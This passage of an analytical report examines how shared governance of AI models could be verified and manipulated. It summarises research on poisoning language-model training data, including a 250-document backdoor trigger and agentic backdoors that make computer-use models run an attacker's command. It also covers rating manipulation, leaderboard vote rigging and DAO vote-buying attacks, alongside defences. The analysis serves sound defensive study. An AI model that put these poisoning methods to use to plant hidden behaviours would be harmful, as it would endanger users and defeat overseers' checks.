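A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing private information such as the model's weights. The developer expresses the calculation as equations, publishes a fingerprint of the numbers in it, and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the result were false. A common technique checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. Anyone can then check the proof, usually within seconds, without trusting a chip maker or a committee.

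Producing the proof is extremely slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 20 to 40 minutes to run and 14 to 29 days to prove. Proofs take this long because they have to account for every intermediate value and use a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips aren't designed for. Using whole numbers avoids the rounding problem, but the developer has to convert the model first, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from normal training.

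These figures are for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties each proof to rules about where the data came from, which would suit a community that had voted on data sources. Xia and colleagues report that its method takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, but they found no model size for those times. Proofs of full training are less advanced. An earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier.

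*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this burden by proving how the finished model performs, regardless of how the developer trained it. An auditor picks a measure and an acceptable range, and the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights. The auditor reveals the test questions only after that, so the developer can't train for them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds.

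This would suit the credit union fairly well, because its members care more about whether the chatbot gives warnings than about how it learned to. However, the measures are simple, such as the probability the model assigns to the wanted answer, and a warning can be correct but useless. The operator could also pass the test with one model and give customers another. Proving which model produced an answer is becoming practical, since Xia and colleagues list a commercial system that does this for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second.

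| Method | What it proves | Whom outsiders must trust | Cost | Largest training demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee re-runs random sections | Those sections followed the declared procedure, within a tolerance | Most of the committee | 14.3% more computing | Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Developer's machines re-run random steps | Those steps used the declared data and procedure | The protected program | Up to 19% more time | Short runs of a 2-billion-parameter model |
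| Trusted hardware | The declared program ran on the declared data | The chip maker | Usually low | Unclear |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every operation in a step was correct | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | About 1,000 times the step itself | Single LoRA steps on a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge test of a finished model | Its score on the auditor's questions | The auditor who chooses the questions | 131 seconds for the main operations | None, because it doesn't check training |

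None of these methods checks the translation stage. A developer could prove that it trained on exactly the 20,000 examples it stated, but members would still have to read some of them to judge whether they reflect the result of the vote.

### Forfeiting a deposit

If developers forfeit a deposit when they can't prove that they carried out a vote, as Allen and colleagues suggest, outsiders don't have to prove wrongdoing. The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Su and colleagues calculate the minimum for random checks as

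deposit > (S + (1 − p) × G) / (p − e) − R,

where S is what the developer saves by cheating, G is its private gain if it gets away with it, p is the chance that the checks catch it, e is the chance that they wrongly fail an honest developer, and R is the payment for the job.

Suppose a company charges a credit union $120,000 for fine-tuning and, by cheating, could save $60,000 and make a private gain of $50,000. The checks wrongly fail an honest company 0.5% of the time. To deter cheating, the company's deposit must exceed about $202,000 if the checks catch cheating 30% of the time, or about $2.3 million if they catch it only 5% of the time.

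Deposits are therefore realistic for small jobs with good checks but much less so for leading developers. If ignoring a vote were worth $1 billion to a company, the deposit would have to be about $2.4 billion to deter this, even with a 30% chance of detection. An honest company would then lose about $12 million per job on average to false alarms, so it would need a right of appeal. Outsiders would also find it hard to estimate how much a company gains by ignoring a vote, and a company that gains more than they expected could ignore the vote and accept losing the deposit.

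Somebody also has to control the rules for taking the deposit. On a network like Bittensor, the three keyholders who approve upgrades could change those rules. A bank could instead hold the deposit under a contract.

### Contracts, licences, audits and legal duties

A contract is probably the best option for the credit union, because as a paying customer it has bargaining power that ChatGPT's individual users lack. The contract could require the supplier to carry out members' votes within 60 days, let an auditor test each update before release, keep the last approved version, and restore it within a day on request. It could also treat missing training records as a breach, which would put the burden of proof on the supplier, as the deposit scheme does.

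A licence sets conditions for using something the developer needs, such as recordings or code. A community could license its data on condition that it can veto later updates to the model. This binds only developers who need permission and can't easily get similar data elsewhere, and the community can enforce the condition only if it notices a breach. A community that hosts its own model, as Te Hiku Media does, can control updates without a licence.

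An auditor needs more power than OpenAI's expert testers had. A contract or a law has to give the auditor access to the training records and either a veto or a right to publish the findings. The auditor also should not depend on the developer for future work.

A law could require even developers who would never sign such a contract to keep training records, admit auditors or honour any public commitment to act on the result of a vote. But regulators would decide which cases to pursue, and they are better placed to enforce minimum standards for everyone than one community's preferences about its chatbot.

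Organisations that share sensitive data already rely heavily on legal safeguards. Allen and colleagues report that organisations pooling medical records usually use ordinary cloud services, with data-use agreements and procedures to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They warn that complying with HIPAA doesn't guarantee that data is secure, and see trusted hardware as a useful addition. An attestation from this hardware would also make a data-use agreement easier to enforce, since a hospital could use it to show a court which program had used its records.

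## How open participation can be manipulated

Proof that a developer faithfully carried out a decision has little value if dishonest people shaped the decision. They can contribute harmful training data, give dishonest feedback, or gain votes through false identities or payment. Developers who make every decision themselves face some of the same attacks, because they also train on public text and users' ratings.

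### Harmful training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In this case, the model wrote gibberish after a particular phrase.

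One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether an attack succeeded.

Writing gibberish on cue is a narrow behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it survives later fine-tuning. Two studies from 2026 tested whether other behaviours do, and got different results.

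*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much text from public comment sections would reach a training set. About 3.4% of the sampled web pages had comments, 72% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. An attempt on a random page therefore has a 0.13% chance of success, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible only with automation. The researchers also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. At the highest dose, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

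Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relationship with size. They trained models to operate a computer and planted a backdoor that made the models run an attacker's command. After clean fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Ordinary ability tests did not reveal the backdoor. But the poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents by the paper's figures. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a less effective trigger, the rate was 1.4%.

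The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every kind of manipulation. The preference between two companies may have faded because it had to compete with everything else the model read about them, whereas the response to a rare trigger may have survived because nothing in clean data contradicts it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that random corruption reduces a model's overall quality by an amount that grows with the poisoned share of the data. Ruining a model for everyone takes far more poisoned material than planting one hidden response.

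Volunteer projects have particular reason to be careful about manipulation. The average contributor to the Aya dataset supplied about 68 examples, so four such people could supply over 250. That may not have been enough to poison Aya, because the number of examples needed depends on the behaviour being targeted and the stage of training. In InstructLab, a teacher model wrote many more examples in the style of each contribution, so it could also have multiplied a harmful one that got past the reviewers.

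Speakers of smaller languages face a higher risk because, as Graf and colleagues point out, an attacker can more easily saturate the available text in a language when little of it is online. They add that open-data projects give attackers more information by publishing their sources and filters, though nobody has measured how much this helps.

### Dishonest ratings

A 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users showed that sincere ratings can accidentally make a model worse. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could make a model worse on purpose. Their simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any customer can. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the attacker's ratings mixed with honest ones.

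| What the attacker wanted | Dishonest ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an imaginary animal | 200 of 2,000 | Chosen in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% |
| False financial news | 100, alongside 10,000 honest ones | Chosen in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% |
| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | Present in 60% of open-ended answers |
| False claims in open-ended answers | 5,000 of 10,000 | Present in 16% of answers |

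Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice, because they offer the false answer as an option. In open-ended answers, false claims rarely appeared until a very large share of the ratings were dishonest. Insecure code is more worrying, perhaps because the model could already write it and the attack only had to make it do so more often. With another common training method, the reported effects were much smaller, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers, although Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable. They couldn't test the safeguards that companies use.

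Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in theory, one strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage to some training methods. These experiments suggest that a single user's influence in practice is narrower, but large enough to matter for a subject that few other people rate.

Degrading the ratings as a whole takes many more people. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random share of preference labels before training two reward models. Halving the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers required reversing about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The standard accuracy test barely detected the problem, since reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing labels on the closest comparisons did much more harm than reversing the same number of easy ones, so a small group that concentrated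 on contested questions could have a disproportionate effect.

Public ratings also affect which models people choose. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The researchers could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. Using 1.7 million real votes, they estimated that 3,127 dishonest votes would move a model from fifth place to first. Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt at the time.

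### Bought and borrowed votes

DAOs provide the clearest real cases of captured votes, because their votes control money. In September 2026 an attacker spent $20,200 on the tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that had been in maintenance mode since June. According to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, this bought enough votes to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker took $1.8 million, about 89 times what the tokens cost, before the network's operators stopped the attack. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026) reports a cheaper attack a month earlier, in which about $951 of tokens led to a loss of $8.5 million without any fault in the software.

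These attacks were cheap because a token's price can fall far below the value of what its holders control. If a DAO governed a model and investors lost interest in its token, an attacker could buy control of the model for very little, even while a hospital still relied on it.

Some takeovers happen openly. In 2024 a group led by a large investor asked Compound, the lending DAO, to put tokens worth $24 million into a product the group ran. The Defiant's *Compound governance attack reveals inherent vulnerabilities of DAOs* describes three attempts. The first was cancelled because members objected, and 88% of votes went against the second. The third passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636 after the group had gathered more voting power. Compound's community called this an attack, but the group won under the DAO's own rules. Investors who bought tokens to make a chatbot recommend their products could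 also claim that they had won legitimately.

Buyers can rent votes without owning the tokens. On Arbitrum, another large DAO, one user paid about $10,000 to borrow the votes of 19.3 million tokens for a committee election. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* values those tokens at over $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.15% of the tokens' value. Token-weighted voting relies on voters losing money if they decide badly, but someone who rents votes for one election doesn't have that incentive. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes vote buying as an existing practice and sets out ways for DAOs to allow, regulate or restrict it. Where a few wallets already hold most of the stake, as in many Bittensor subnets, a buyer may need to persuade only a few people. Quadratic voting reduces large holders' advantage, but only if they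 can't split their tokens between wallets.

None of these cases involved an AI model, and a model would be harder to seize this way because whoever has to retrain it can refuse. Allen and colleagues complain that DAO decisions about models "lack teeth" without mature verifiable training, but that weakness also gives an honest developer a chance to stop a captured vote. Votes that bind the developer more reliably therefore need better protection against capture.

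### What defences cost in openness

| Defence | What it does best | Who loses influence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Stop one person from posing as many | People who can't or won't identify themselves | Real people who sell their votes |
| Reputation | Reduces the weight of erratic or suspicious raters | Newcomers and honest people with unusual views | Attackers who imitate normal behaviour |
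| Random selection | Stops a group from flooding a process with volunteers | Everyone who isn't selected | Bribery of the people who are |
| Robust aggregation | Limits the effect of extreme contributions | Honest minorities | Small changes with a narrow purpose |
| Review before training | Removes recognisably harmful material | Contributors whom the reviewers reject | Harmful text that looks ordinary |
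| Emergency veto | Limits the damage from a bad decision | The majority that made the decision | Damage that nobody notices |

Even lenient identity checks can be useful. Logging in with an existing email account or phone number takes most honest users little effort, while an attacker has to obtain many accounts. However, according to the leaderboard study, people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Limits on use make each false account less useful to an attacker. Because Chatbot Arena picks models at random, casting the 3,127 votes in the simulation required asking about 206,000 questions. With a limit of 50 questions per account per day, an attacker would need about 4,120 accounts to finish in a day.

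Reputation systems can change the result even when nobody is cheating. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters tended to see more harm, so a filter meant to improve quality would also have made the model stricter. Inconsistency had little to do with demographic group or ideology, which is some reassurance that the filter wouldn't silence a particular community.

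Hiding the exact scores can help catch more careful attackers. In the leaderboard simulations, crude attackers stood out because their votes differed from other people's, but attackers whose votes followed the public rankings escaped detection. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores exposed them, because their votes followed the errors too, but it also gave honest readers a less accurate leaderboard.

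Random selection limits manipulation well if most of the people invited take part. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of the 100,000 people eligible to decide on a model's principles. In an open vote, if all 1,000 take part but only 2% of the others do, the attacker has about a third of the votes. If everyone invited accepted, a randomly selected panel of 100 would include one of the attacker's people on average. But if all of the attacker's people accept and only 9% of honest invitees do, roughly the participation rate in Meta's 2023 forum, the panel would include about ten. Organisers can reduce this problem by paying participants, but they also need a reliable list of real people to draw from.

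Robust aggregation can't distinguish an organised attack from an honest minority. If 90 raters give a feature a weight of 1 and ten give it 10, the median is 1 whether those ten are attackers or the only speakers of a dialect. Covenant-72B used a related protection, scaling each participant's changes relative to the median size so that, as Lidin and colleagues explain, an abnormally large update couldn't dominate the average. But a backdoor may not need a large update. Covenant-72B's other main check measured whether contributions improved text prediction, and a poisoned model can do well on such a test.

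If an attacker submits 10,000 documents and needs 250 to get through, reviewers or filters must catch more than 97.5% of them before training. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously. This would also remove some honest writing, and the loss would matter most for languages with little text online. Community reviewers who know the language could help, though they would have considerable power over what the model learns.

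Emergency vetoes have worked in practice. After the Neutron attack, validators halted the connected Cosmos Hub network for about 24 hours and moved around 1.73 million tokens out of the attacker's wallet. This prevented a much larger loss, but it also showed that a group of companies could stop a supposedly decentralised network and take someone's tokens, so ordinary token holders didn't have the final say. Delaying proposals is less drastic, but it helps only if someone is watching during the delay. In August 2026, a delay gave the cryptocurrency exchange Binance time to spot a malicious proposal against a DAO's $1.2 million treasury, with under 48 hours left before it could take effect, according to Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*.

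Limiting what the finished model can do places no burden on participants. Hu and colleagues recommend confining a model to a restricted part of a computer, checking its commands before they run and asking a person to approve risky ones. These measures can stop an undetected backdoor, but they do little about a chatbot that gives biased answers.

A project can use different defences at different stages. Anyone could suggest a principle or report a fault anonymously, because a bad suggestion does no harm until somebody adopts it. Stricter checks make more sense for the people who approve training data or vote on a release.

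### Which risks are new

Most research on data poisoning concerns ordinary centralised development, in which an attacker posts something online and a company collects it without consulting anyone. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public image dataset, for about $60. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could also infiltrate the contractors that companies hire to write fine-tuning data.

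Whoever runs a rating system could manipulate it. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then, in some cases, secretly showed them the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. A dishonest organiser could therefore probably alter people's ratings even if participants could check them. Honest mistakes can also distort ratings. Wu describes a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples. People found it by inspecting the data months after its release, which they couldn't have done with a company's private ratings.

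| Risk | Under central control | What shared control changes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | Already present | Publishing data and filters helps both attackers and people looking for poison |
| Dishonest user ratings | Already present if the company trains on ratings | Published ratings would let outsiders look for suspicious patterns |
| Infiltrated contributors | Present among staff and contractors | Adds volunteers whom nobody has vetted |
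| Secret changes by insiders | A few people may be able to make them | Harder if independent bodies inspect training and approve updates |
| False identities | Can distort a consultation, but the company can ignore the result | Can decide the outcome if the vote is binding |
| Bought votes | No public vote to buy | A new risk, especially where votes are tradable |
| Slow response to an attack | Company leaders can act at once | A new risk unless someone can suspend the model alone |

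Shared control clearly adds the last two risks and makes false identities more dangerous. It mostly makes the first two risks more visible, and it could reduce the risk from insiders. Nobody appears to have measured whether that reduction outweighs the added risks, partly because companies rarely publish details of insider attacks, whereas thefts from DAOs are public. Counting known incidents would therefore make open systems look worse than they are.

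The balance also depends on how a project shares control. An elected board of patients' groups, unions and universities can't sell its seats on an exchange, and its members know one another's identities. A DAO with tradable tokens and anonymous members is exposed to nearly every risk in the table. Opening a model to more contributors without letting any of them inspect or block updates may be the worst arrangement, because it lets in more attackers without making the developer's own staff easier to check.
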